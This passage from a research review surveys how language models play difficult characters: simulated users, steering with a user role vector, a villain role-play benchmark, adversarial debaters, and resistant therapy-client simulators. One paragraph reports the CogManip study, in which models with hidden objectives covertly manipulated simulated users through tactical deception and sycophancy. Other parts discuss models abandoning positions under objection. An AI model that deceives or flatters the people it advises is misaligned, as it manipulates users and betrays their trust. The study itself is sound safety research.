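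Naous and colleagues found the same thing when they trained models to imitate users. They trained a base model and its assistant-tuned version on the same conversations, and the base model then matched real users' wording better. So a million training examples had not entirely removed the effect of the assistant training.

A model's role also affects how readily it yields. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a description of the user's background and personality. This made the models more sympathetic both as advisers on personal problems and as opponents in a debate. As advisers, they also became more willing to question how the user saw the problem, but as opponents they became more open to the user's view. One model was also tested in ten-round debates, where it abandoned its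 position more often when the challenger argued from personal experience. Telling the model a great deal about Ruth could therefore make Colin a softer opponent, although Colin needs 900 pounds and so has more reason to hold out than a debater who is allowed to reconsider.

### The user role vector

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for assistant bias inside the model. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a series of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. A list like this can also give a direction in the space of possible activations, just as two numbers can give a direction on a map. *Steering* means shifting the activations in a chosen direction while the model writes and seeing how the text changes.

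The researchers took 720 real conversations between people and AI assistants, 30 from each of 24 categories. Their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, wrote reflections on each conversation, some as the user and some as the assistant. Another model discarded reflections that did not fit the assigned role. The researchers recorded the activations at the first token of each remaining reflection, subtracted the assistant's from the user's, and averaged the differences:

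v = (1/N) × Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Here N is the number of conversations, d is one conversation, and h is the list of activations at a given layer. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its subject should largely cancel out. What remains, v, is the *user role vector*. During generation, the researchers added it to the activations at one layer:

new h = h + α × |h| × v/|v|

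The bars stand for the length of a list, measured like the length of an arrow. α sets the strength, so at α = 0.3 the added arrow is 30% as long as the original.

The vector captures how the model represents a user, which may not be very accurate. In the published example, about congratulating a graduate, the reflection written as the user is as polished and contented as the one written as the assistant.

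Steering nevertheless made the model write more like a real user. When asked to request help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the manual and organising the parts. The steered model began, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture." Thirty people rated such requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The average rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. Steering in the opposite direction made requests longer and more formal.

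The next test measured whether the model could predict when a user would leave. It read 735 real conversations one exchange at a time and predicted after each exchange whether the user would continue. Steering increased the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48% to 67%. But it picked the right moment in at most 5.9% of conversations, and at the strongest setting in only 4.4%, the same as without steering. All the conversations lasted eight exchanges, so the additional predicted departures came too early.

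Steering also made the predictions less sensitive, in the sense used for Colin, to what had happened. Without it, the model predicted a departure in 27.0% of the conversations that ended because the user was satisfied and 51.8% of those that ended after the assistant failed. Steering at α = 0.3 raised these figures to 56.0% and 68.5%, which halved the gap from about 25 points to 12.5.

Jeong and colleagues then compared the user vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. They extracted these directions with a method from research on the "Assistant Axis", a direction linked to a model's default persona. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Most traits had negative similarities, with accommodating, rational and cooperative the most negative, but the values were modest. A few traits, including patient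 and deferential, had slightly positive similarities, so pushing Colin along this vector would not necessarily make him impatient or defiant.

In the last set of experiments, the model played a struggling student in mathematics tutoring, and the researchers compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages containing | Real students | No steering | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
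| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Strong steering exaggerated these behaviours by 17.9 percentage points on average. About half of that excess came from questions, which the model asked twice as often as real students even without steering. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate but pushed doubts and mistakes above it.

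A judge model rated overall similarity to the real students at 2.61 out of 5 without steering and 2.73 with it, and nearly all of the gain was in writing style. The score rose to 3.50 when the researchers told the model to reason first, described the particular student and stated how long that student's messages were. When they combined strong steering with such descriptions, the individual student's traits became harder to see. The steering vector makes the model more like a user in general, but may make it less like the particular person it has to play.

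### Other explanations

Models might be soft because their training data contains too little real conflict. The first stage of training probably doesn't have this problem, since it includes plenty of quarrels and base models are good at predicting how people bargain. The shortage is more plausible in the later material, such as the cheerful persona-related sets that Yang and colleagues found. In that case, the examples would make models soft even if nobody had preferred agreement, and fine-tuning on better ones might correct it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one base model on equal numbers of family arguments, without any preference training. One copy would be trained on arguments that end in reconciliation and the other on arguments that don't. If only the first copy produces a soft Colin, the examples are enough to explain his softness.

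Another possible explanation is that the model knows more than the person it plays, as in the WildChat study, where a simulated user disputed errors that the real user had endorsed. This explains resistance in the wrong places better than it explains giving in, since extra knowledge would not make a model drop a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" It could still affect Colin, because the model has probably read advice in favour of refusing repeated loans and may let that advice persuade him. A tester could replace the loan with a dispute in which neither side has the better case, such as which sibling should host a birthday lunch. If Colin gives in just as quickly, extra knowledge is not the reason.

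The instructions may also be part of the problem. If a prompt describes Colin's van and his debts but leaves out that he should refuse to accept Ruth's answer, a model might reasonably treat a friendly settlement as the goal. There is good evidence that instructions matter. Telling the matchmaking simulator that it could be impatient removed almost all of the excess interest it showed on average, and describing the individual student helped far more than steering did.

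Instructions don't remove every difference, though. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart repeated the bargaining and negotiation tests with prompts that assigned a temperament. The base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons with a "selfish" prompt and 102 of 106 with an "emotional" one. Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to how well models predicted that person. Neither team told a model to hold out against someone, so a direct order to resist might have more effect than a temperament or a biography.

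The user role vector can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right. Jeong and colleagues extracted it from finished models, so its correlation with cooperation doesn't show which stage of training produced it. Yao and colleagues cite work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a direction for sycophancy very early in the first stage of OLMo 3's training that was still present in the finished model.

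A more direct test would have every published version of one model, from base to release, play the same Colin against the same lines from Ruth. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so the tester would present the quarrel as a script for the model to continue. In half of the runs, the tester would state explicitly in the prompt that Colin does not accept a refusal. If he softens at a particular stage even with that statement, the training at that stage is responsible. If he softens only without it, the developer can fix this by rewriting the prompt.

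## Hostile and manipulative characters

Colin wants money from his sister, but he doesn't want to hurt her. Some people need to rehearse for someone worse, such as a manager who bullies them or a former partner who twists whatever they say. If assistant training makes characters more cooperative, it should damage roles like these the most.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of models playing fictional villains. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) described a conflict between keeping a model's output safe and keeping its villains convincing. Later that year, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that measures how well models play characters with different moral natures.

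### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

The characters come from a large collection of scenes from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted them into four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, and described each with traits from a list of 77. The test uses 800 characters, 200 from each level. The prompt begins "You are an expert actor, and you will now portray the character", followed by the character's name, profile and scene. This wording makes clear that the task is a performance, to give a model less reason to refuse.

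Models also do the rating. A rater lists each moment at which the character departs from its description and gives the lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The character's score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of all the lapses, Dm is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters who talk a lot and so have more chances to slip.

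In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of a rival, King Erawan. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scene, the rater deducted 5 points because Maeve gave away the location of a key and 3 because she snarled and raged. The total deduction, D, is 8, and the largest, Dm, is 5. Assuming she speaks six times, the score is 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, made one mistake with Maeve, with a severity of 4. On the same assumption, its score is 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

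The bonus for speaking may cause a cold character who speaks rarely to score lower than a chatty one, because four more turns add 0.6 points, enough to cancel a lapse of severity 1.

| Level | Characters | Share of the full collection | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
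| 4 | Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores fall most, by 0.43 points, between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 points lower than egoists. The larger drop is more worrying for rehearsal, since a difficult boss or relative is more likely to be selfish than malicious.

The differences are consistent but not huge. One extra point of severity lowers a character's score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the whole gap between paragons and villains equals about one extra point of severity per character, if both speak equally often.

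Yi and colleagues also ran seven models with and without explicit reasoning, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. Reasoning lowered the average score for egoists from 2.74 to 2.69 and for villains from 2.59 to 2.57. But the effect varied by model. Grok 4 Fast improved at every level, while Qwen3-Max's score for egoists dropped from 2.53 to 2.18.

Models that users rated highly as chatbots did not always play villains well. GLM-4.6 came first of 18 entries for villains but only tenth in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place in Arena but came fourteenth for villains. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both, placing first in Arena and fourth for villains.

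### Shouting instead of scheming

In the original story, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan, who turns her down because she is his brother's wife. GLM-4.6 turned this into a duel of hints and provocations in which neither character gained much advantage. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces". The rater deducted 16 points from Claude's scene and 8 from GLM-4.6's.

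Maeve's profile describes a master of manipulation who uses charm and deception. She needs to get into the tower, and insulting its owner doesn't help. Claude Opus 4.1 played her as more hostile and made her a weaker opponent, like the version of Colin who shouts at Ruth and forgets to ask for the 900 pounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's characters in the jersey dispute were also furious but always settled.

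Yi and colleagues report that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression, but they give only one scene as an example and don't count how often it happened. Their lists of the five worst-played and five best-played villains offer a little more evidence. Of the ten characters, only two have "cold" among their traits, Kate from *East of Eden* and Dr Traylor from *A Little Life*, and both are on the worst-played list. The only two with "irritable", including the explosive Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, are on the best-played list. Violent and manipulative characters appear on both lists. The pattern fits the idea that a bad temper is easier to play than coldness, but ten characters are too few to settle the matter.

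In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of which parts of an immoral character models portray poorly. They divided the profiles of 211 characters into parts, such as personality, relationships and motives, and classified each part as moral or immoral. They then put three characters at a time into a scene and checked how the quality of the role-play changed as more of them were immoral in a given part. Immoral personality traits made little difference, while immoral goals and values lowered the scores most. A model may thus give a character the right manner but lose track of what he wants. Colin, for example, would sound resentful without working towards the money.

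Deceit may be a separate difficulty. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for features inside Llama 3.3 70B that were more active when it answered as a manipulative, entitled persona than as a kind one. They strengthened three of these features, asked the model how it would act in different situations, and scored its answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the darkest. The score for retaliating against a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4, and the score for reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. But the scores for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1.

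Berg and Lulla also tried a plain prompt that assigned the model a Machiavellian persona. With this persona, the model's answers averaged 4.83 out of 5 over all 12 situations, so it must have claimed to be willing to deceive as well. Yet in a game where it could gain by misleading a trusting partner, it chose the same messages as it did without the persona. The game had only six rounds and the study tested only one model, but the result shows why a tester should not rely on asking a character how ruthless he is.

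All of these models are fairly old. Two 2026 studies tested newer ones, but neither reran Moral RolePlay, and their results suggest different conclusions.

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) compares how real candidates and language models responded in 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character. The real candidates attacked their opponent's character in return 32% of the time. Five models playing those candidates did so 17% of the time on average and otherwise mostly argued about the facts. GPT-5.1 counterattacked in 13% of its replies, while Gemini 3 Pro (26%) and Grok 4.1 (25%) came closer to the human rate.

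When the models did hit back, they often became crude, which resembles Maeve's outburst. Some of the crudeness may be accurate role-play, though. One published example of an abusive reply comes from Grok playing Donald Trump, whose real answer to the same attack was also harsh.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that newer models can manipulate. It gave 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hidden objective and had each play an AI assistant advising a simulated user in 1,000 situations. A judge model that could also read their private reasoning scored the conversations for 15 kinds of manipulation. Tactical deception and a form of sycophancy were among the three most common. No model flatly denied a fact or doubled down on a falsehood in the 13,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the four most manipulative models and GPT-5.4 was not,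 so a capable model does not have to be this manipulative.

This is nearly the reverse of the Maeve scene, with plenty of covert influence and no open conflict. The role probably explains some of the difference. A manipulative adviser can keep an assistant's friendly manner, whereas Maeve has to be charming and menacing at once. A model may therefore be better at playing a Colin who says "You're the only one who ever believed in me" than one who goes cold and waits for Ruth to feel guilty. A developer would have to test this, because the study's models did not play relatives and GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the judge.

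The wording of the prompt may matter too. The Moral RolePlay prompt gives the model a profile and a scene but no rules about how the character should fight. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a more explicit prompt, which tells the model playing Lord Malachar, an undead king, to "reject attempts at redemption, friendship, or alliance". A similar rule for a manipulative Colin would also have to describe his tactics, because an order to stay menacing could produce more shouting instead of manipulation.

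### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, suppresses deceit and selfishness even in fiction, because both conflict with being honest and helpful. Their results support this explanation only weakly.

Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. This order fits an explanation based on safety rules, but the differences are small, and some individual traits contradict it. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains, although no safety rule discourages loyalty. Only 23 villains were loyal, while 181 were cruel, so the average for loyal villains is less certain. But the 110 loyal paragons also had a higher average penalty than the cruel villains, at 3.43.

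Traits also explain little about an individual character's penalty. Kate from *East of Eden* is malicious, cruel, selfish, manipulative and cold, and her penalty was 3.70. Lilith from *City of Glass* has the same traits, except that she is wise instead of cold, and her penalty was only 1.89.

Each model's scores for villains and paragons don't clearly support the further claim that villains are hardest for the models with the strongest safety training, particularly the Claude models. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower for villains than for paragons, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 lower. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 lower and Grok 4 Fast 0.75 lower. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked below every Claude model in the villain ranking.

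Scheming characters may be harder to write. A schemer has to say one thing, want another and keep track of what everyone knows, while an honest character can say what he thinks. Researchers could separate difficulty from morality by testing characters who deceive for good reasons, such as an undercover police officer or a daughter planning a surprise party. If models play these characters as badly as villains, the problem is the deception itself. A shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. Villains are rare in the collection of scenes, but egoists are more common than paragons, and models still play egoists much worse.

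Model raters add doubt, because a rater with similar training might misjudge villains in the same way as the model playing them. When Jun and colleagues checked their model ratings against human ones, the human raters also gave lower marks to multi-character scenes with mostly immoral characters, by 0.50 points out of 5 for one model and 0.24 for another. So the weakness is probably real, whatever causes it.

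Yi and colleagues did not compare any model before and after safety training. Jun and colleagues came closer by comparing OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training. The scores below are GPT-4o's ratings of fidelity to the profile.

| OLMo 3.1 32B | Mostly moral characters | Mostly immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

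Only the second gap is too large to be due to chance. Preference training made the model portray villains less faithfully, but its overall score for scenes with mostly immoral characters still rose from 15.37 to 17.79, mainly because the training also improved its storytelling. Further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, reduced the gap only to 7.66.

Jun and colleagues also had a model rewrite moral characters as immoral ones, keeping their names and basic personal details. For Qwen3 235B, the score fell from 38.06 to 15.89. This supports the view that the profile's content causes the trouble, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Characters who were immoral to begin with scored 29.66, so the rewriting may have produced incoherent characters. The researchers add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which could be harder to portray even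 if training had no effect.

The OLMo result is good evidence that preference training can weaken hostile characters, at least in one family of models. But preference training covers more than safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model family, presents preference training of the reasoning version as a way to improve capability. One of the safety datasets used in that training supplied 927 prompts, compared with 19,365 from a dataset on following precise instructions.

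The assistant version used different data, but safety does not seem to have been the main purpose of that data either. About half of the 7B model's preference data paired answers from a large model with answers from a tiny one. Blank and colleagues found that these pairs taught the model to give in to objections. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 helped choose better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models.

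Villains could soften in the same way. If the large model plays them more gently than the tiny one, a model trained on the contrast might pick up that gentleness from answers about programming. To test this, researchers could start with a version of the model from before preference training and train two copies, one with the safety examples and one without. If both copies then play villains more gently, safety training is not the main cause, and developers might be able to restore hostile characters without weakening the model's safeguards.

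### The adversary who agreed

Fictional villains talk mostly to other characters, but *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) gave an adversary something to oppose. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every member of an assembly drafting a constitution for a community of AI agents. The members included an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half the sessions also had a "Hegemon", an authoritarian with access to texts on authoritarian constitutions. Every debater proposed articles, commented on the others' ideas, made a final argument and voted on each clause.

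The Hegemon voted against 25.4% of clauses overall, but the rate depended heavily on the model. With GLM-4.5-Air, it voted against 94%. With Mistral Small 3.2 and Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer, it voted for every clause in every session.

These two Hegemons already sounded like the cooperative members in their opening proposals, which each debater wrote without seeing anyone else's. The models had failed to take on the character from the start, rather than losing it over the course of the debate.

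Some models apparently make all their characters agree, whether or not the role is hostile, so villainy is unlikely to be the whole reason. Elephant Alpha's libertarian, a respectable character, never voted against anything either, and Mistral's did so only 3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

GLM-4.5-Air's Hegemon was certainly not soft, but its 94% comes from only two sessions and doesn't prove good acting. An authoritarian should welcome clauses that concentrate power and oppose those that limit it. One who rejects nearly everything is close to the brother who always refuses, highly resistant with little room for sensitivity. A tester would need to check which clauses he accepted.

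The finished constitutions covered the same themes with or without the Hegemon, and whether or not he opposed the others, partly because one vote could not defeat a clause. Reading them alone would therefore not have revealed the problem, which was already visible in his first proposals. A developer could run a similar check by asking Colin, before Ruth speaks, to write down what he wants from the call and how he plans to get it. If he writes that he hopes to respect her decision, the model is already playing him too agreeably for the rehearsal to work.

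## Guarded and evasive characters

A character can be difficult without being hostile. Colin might answer Ruth in single words, talk about the garage whenever she mentions the earlier loans, or say "Fine" and ring again on Thursday. The best-studied characters of this kind are simulated therapy clients, which are used to train counsellors and to test AI counsellors. A therapy client has come for help but still avoids the subjects that matter most, so a model playing one has to withhold information it has about the client.

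### What counsellors mean by resistance

In counselling theory, resistance means avoiding or reducing the disclosure a counsellor asks for, because disclosing would be uncomfortable or frightening. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Akira Otani (1989) and sorts resistant replies into five types. In the invented examples below, a counsellor has asked a man why he stopped visiting his father.

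| Type | What the client does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Takes over and rejects the counsellor's direction | "We're not doing my father today. I want to talk about my sleep." |
| Emotional | Answers with anger, tears or despair | "What does it matter? Everyone gives up on me in the end." |
| Defensive | Questions the counsellor's competence or method | "Did they teach you that one on a course?" |
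| Avoidant | Changes the subject or buries it in detail | "It's a long drive. They've had roadworks there since March." |
| Outwardly compliant | Goes along on the surface and gives nothing away | "Yes, I suppose that's something to think about." |

Compliant resistance is the hardest type to recognise, because the same words could be sincere. Liu and colleagues had a model label clients' replies, and at first it often mislabelled ordinary cooperation as compliant resistance. They then told it to use the label only where the client's apparent cooperation blocked what the counsellor was trying to explore. With this and other changes to the instructions, agreement between the model and human counsellors rose from 0.58 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

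### Clients who open up too soon

*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) presents SimPatient, which uses GPT-4o to play an animated patient with a drinking problem. Trainees use it to practise motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the patient's own reasons for changing. After every message, the system updates four scores for the patient, including confidence in resisting alcohol and awareness of the problem.

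Ten professional counsellors and eight students each had three ten-minute sessions with one patient. On average, they rated the realism of the patient's changes 7.9 out of 10 (7.5 among professionals, 8.4 among students). In interviews, though, several wanted more resistance and more ambivalence (both wanting and not wanting to change). One professional asked for "some really hardcore resistance", and another pointed out that many of the skills they were practising only apply when a patient is resistant or ambivalent. A student said real patients relapse much more often. Some also noticed that the patient could not lie convincingly about what had happened between sessions.

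*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng et al., 2026) describes the same problem in other simulators. Clients disclose too readily, accept the therapist's reinterpretations without objecting, and settle their core problems in a single session. The researchers ran three older simulators on GPT-4o with the same therapist and case. The client played by Patient-ψ, which works from a chart of the client's beliefs, had revealed her fear of criticism and the feeling of "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn, and was proposing her own solutions by the middle of the session. AnnaAgent, which varies the client's emotions, expressed strong emotion but never pushed back. ConsistentMI was playing a client who did not yet want to change, but it agreed with everything the therapist reflected back and ended in a string of thank-yous and goodbyes.

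The developers of a rival system chose these excerpts from a single case, but *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models with people. The simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than the human role-players. Counsellors mostly reflected the facts back to the simulated clients, but they had to steer the conversation more with the human role-players, whose problems became clear gradually. The humans were acting too, so the comparison shows that models are easier clients than human actors, and real clients might differ from both.

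### Making the client earn trust

Sabour and colleagues blame the opening instructions, because a model given the client's whole history there tends to use it. Labeling the client "resistant" doesn't solve this. The label makes the client more resistant overall, but about equally so to a kind therapist and a dismissive one.

The PatientAct system holds back part of the client's history. It splits the history into items, each with a trust threshold, which is higher for a childhood rejection than for trouble getting out of bed. The client's trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a model scores the therapist's effect on trust, raising or lowering it by 0.25 for a slight change or 0.5 for a significant one. From the starting level, a memory with a threshold of 3.5 would need at least two significant increases or four slight ones.

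When the therapist raises a subject, the program looks up the relevant items and releases those the client trusts the therapist enough to share. If a painful item is still withheld, the program signals that the therapist is getting close to something sensitive. The model then chooses an emotional reaction, such as feeling understood or challenged, and a matching behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, the model also chooses a form, such as saying very little, changing the subject or becoming defensive.

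The researchers wanted trust to be easier to damage than to build, because a study of 212 real counselling sessions had found frequent small gains in trust and rarer, larger losses. But the permitted steps are the same size in both directions, so whether trust falls faster than it rises depends on the model's judgement, which may be too forgiving.

Raters with a background in psychology scored 80 conversations of 15 turns each, without knowing which system had produced them. PatientAct averaged 3.82 out of 5 for quality of resistance, against 3.15 for the best of the older simulators. It also scored higher for pace of disclosure (4.15 against 3.65) and realism (4.15 against 3.52). Models apparently withhold information better when it isn't in their instructions. When the researchers put the full profile back into the opening instructions, the resistance score fell to 2.78, lower than any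 of the older systems. Leaving every item unlocked reduced it to 2.88.

Relying on GPT-5.4 as a judge would have misled the developers. It rated a version of PatientAct without the reaction and behaviour steps above the full version on all five measures, while people rated that version lower on all five. GPT-5.4 also gave ConsistentMI the highest score for resistance, perhaps because its resistance is more obvious and structured.

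The therapist in these tests was a model instructed not to teach techniques or push for a resolution. The ratings therefore provide little evidence of how PatientAct's clients respond to a therapist who pries or lectures, as a beginner is likely to do.

### Training a model to resist

Liu and colleagues doubt that instructions can make an assistant-tuned model resist convincingly, so they trained a model, ResistClient, to do it. Published counselling transcripts were of limited use because the people who prepare them tend to leave out difficult behaviour for ethical and privacy reasons. The researchers therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, add resistance to real Chinese conversations.

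DeepSeek first summarised each of 1,849 conversations as a client profile covering the client's complaints, what made them vulnerable, what triggered the problem, what keeps it going, and what helps. Counsellors who checked 200 profiles accepted 53% at first and 82% after the researchers improved the instructions.

DeepSeek then looked for moments when the counsellor was likely to provoke that particular client. Direct advice might trigger controlling resistance in someone with a strong need for control, and a question about a painful conflict might make a habitual avoider change the subject. Where it found such a moment, it rewrote the client's reply and up to three of the following turns, and added a label and a motive. In one example, a counsellor asks about a client's distant relationship with their mother, and the rewritten client says, "I feel that question is a bit too direct." The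 process produced 1,761 conversations containing resistance.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this material. The model learned to produce the type of reaction, the reply and the reason for it.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on the client's reasoning. For each turn of new conversations with an AI counsellor, the model wrote three candidate replies. Before each reply, it set out which parts of the profile mattered, how the client was feeling at that moment, and how the client would react. Four counsellors scored these three steps (r₁, r₂ and r₃), the reply itself (r₄), and whether the reply carried out the decision (r₅). The rewards for the four parts of the output were

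(r₁, r₂, r₃ + r₅, r₄ + r₅)

Because r₅ counts twice, a model that decides to be evasive but then confesses frankly loses marks for both the decision and the reply. Each step's score also depends on the steps after it, so misreading the client counts against the model if it leads to a poor reply.

To test ResistClient, the researchers replayed 100 conversations with the counsellor's lines fixed and had different models write the client's side. They described the five types to every model and told it to decide from the context whether to resist. In the table, precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that came at suitable moments, and recall is the share of suitable moments at which it resisted. Counsellors rated the timing from 0 to 2.

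| Model | Precision | Recall | Turns with resistance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResistClient | 70.4% | 79.0% | 38.0% | 1.58 |
| ResistClient before reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 73.9% | 39.4% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.3% | 62.9% | 35.9% | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9% | 57.6% | 36.9% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 36.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 1.04 |

GPT-5.1 resisted almost as often as ResistClient, and the untrained Qwen3 resisted more often than either. With a good description of resistance in their instructions, these models had no shortage of it. They put it in the wrong places, much as the simulated users in the WildChat study did. (The paper also says that the untrained Qwen3 had a strong bias towards cooperation, which is difficult to square with these figures.)

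ResistClient's lead is probably smaller than it looks. The test conversations came from the set that DeepSeek had rewritten, so resistance largely counts as "suitable" if it appears where DeepSeek had put it. ResistClient had trained on that same set, and the paper does not describe holding any of it back for testing. The four counsellors who rated the results had also supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, so the model may have learned their preferences.

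When DeepSeek played the client, it often failed to resist at points where it had earlier written resistance. It had the whole conversation to work from when rewriting, but as the client it had to respond one turn at a time. The gap is like the one between a Colin who holds out in a script and one who gives in to a live user. Some of the gap may be harmless, because a conversation usually has several points where a client could plausibly resist.

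The deeper problem is that an assistant-tuned model chose the types of resistance in ResistClient's training data. Compliant resistance is the most common, with 1,277 instances, followed by defensive (975), emotional (624), avoidant (363) and controlling (116). Liu and colleagues consider this realistic for China, where they say clients seldom confront a counsellor openly. But polite vagueness is also probably easier for such a model to write than a fight for control, and either explanation would produce similar counts.

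There is better evidence that ResistClient reacts to how the counsellor behaves. In a test with 100 client profiles, eight AI counsellors each talked to it. It resisted in 38% of its turns with Psyche-R1 and 52% with MeChat, both models trained for counselling. Human counsellors rated Psyche-R1's handling of resistance at 2.08 out of 3 and MeChat's at 1.61. The other six followed the same pattern fairly closely, with higher-rated counsellors meeting less resistance. However, the raters were judging the same conversations, so a counsellor that happened to face a more difficult client could also have looked less skilled.

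ResistClient was also compared with the three simulators that Sabour and colleagues used. Its clients cooperated in 60.8% of their replies, compared with 87.9% for Patient-ψ and 62.3% for ConsistentMI when restricted to low receptivity settings. But counsellors rated ConsistentMI's realism at 2.01 out of 3, below ResistClient's 2.39. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rating to repetitive refusals.

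The two studies rank the three older simulators for realism in opposite orders. Sabour and colleagues' raters put Patient-ψ first, AnnaAgent second and ConsistentMI last, while Liu and colleagues' counsellors put ConsistentMI first and Patient-ψ last. The studies used different languages and settings, which may explain the reversal. Each team's own system ranked above all three in its own study, so a developer choosing between PatientAct and ResistClient would need an independent trial.

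### A couple who escalate on schedule

A common pattern in couples therapy is the *demand–withdraw cycle*, in which one partner criticises and presses for change, the other goes quiet or becomes defensive, and this provokes more criticism. In *Simulating Couple Conflict*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated couple for therapists to practise on. Alex, who demands, and Jordan, who withdraws, both run on GPT-4o mini.

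The session has six stages: greeting, problem raising, escalation, de-escalation, enactment (in which one partner tells the other directly about feelings such as hurt or fear) and wrap-up. After each message from the therapist, a controller (another model call) reads the recent conversation and picks the stage. The program then gives each partner instructions for that stage. During escalation, Alex says things like "you always" and "you never", while Jordan shuts down, turns sarcastic or counter-attacks. They can argue for up to five turns unless the therapist interrupts. During de-escalation, Alex resists the therapist's view at first and then begins to consider it, while Jordan cautiously opens up.

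Some stage changes follow fixed rules instead of the controller's judgement. The couple cannot escalate in the first five turns. If they are still raising problems at turn 7 and have not yet escalated, the program makes them escalate. After two consecutive turns of escalation, it makes them calm down. The researchers added this last rule because in a pilot study the fighting sometimes went on so long that therapists never reached the later stages.

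Twenty-one licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 with a simpler version, without knowing which was which. They rated the staged couple 4.16 out of 5 for overall realism and 3.95 for likely value in training novices, compared with 2.71 and 2.62 for the simpler one. The difference in realism was particularly large for problem raising, escalation and de-escalation. A judge model scored the partners as keeping to their roles as demander and withdrawer in 70.7% of turns, compared with 4.9% in the simpler version.

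That last comparison shows that a bare prompt produces an unconvincing couple, but it doesn't show whether the stages helped. The simpler version's instructions gave each partner only a name, the scenario and a difficulty setting. They didn't tell Alex to demand or Jordan to withdraw, and in one scenario Alex has had an affair, which would make Jordan the more natural accuser. A single prompt describing the two roles might have done as well as the stages.

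The fixed rules also limit what a therapist can learn from the couple's reactions. One participant said that focusing on specific details had helped Jordan to see Alex's feelings and soften. This focus may have helped, but the program would have moved the couple to the calmer stage after two turns of escalation, whatever the therapist said.

### Realistic or merely stubborn?

An earlier project shows how resistance can go wrong in the other direction. Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions*, used GPT-4 to play two patients for medical training. The "accuser" is a bus driver in chronic pain who finds fault with everyone treating him. The "rationaliser" is a manager with depression who insists he has a vitamin deficiency and cites facts to prove it. Both reject any suggestion that their symptoms have a psychological cause.

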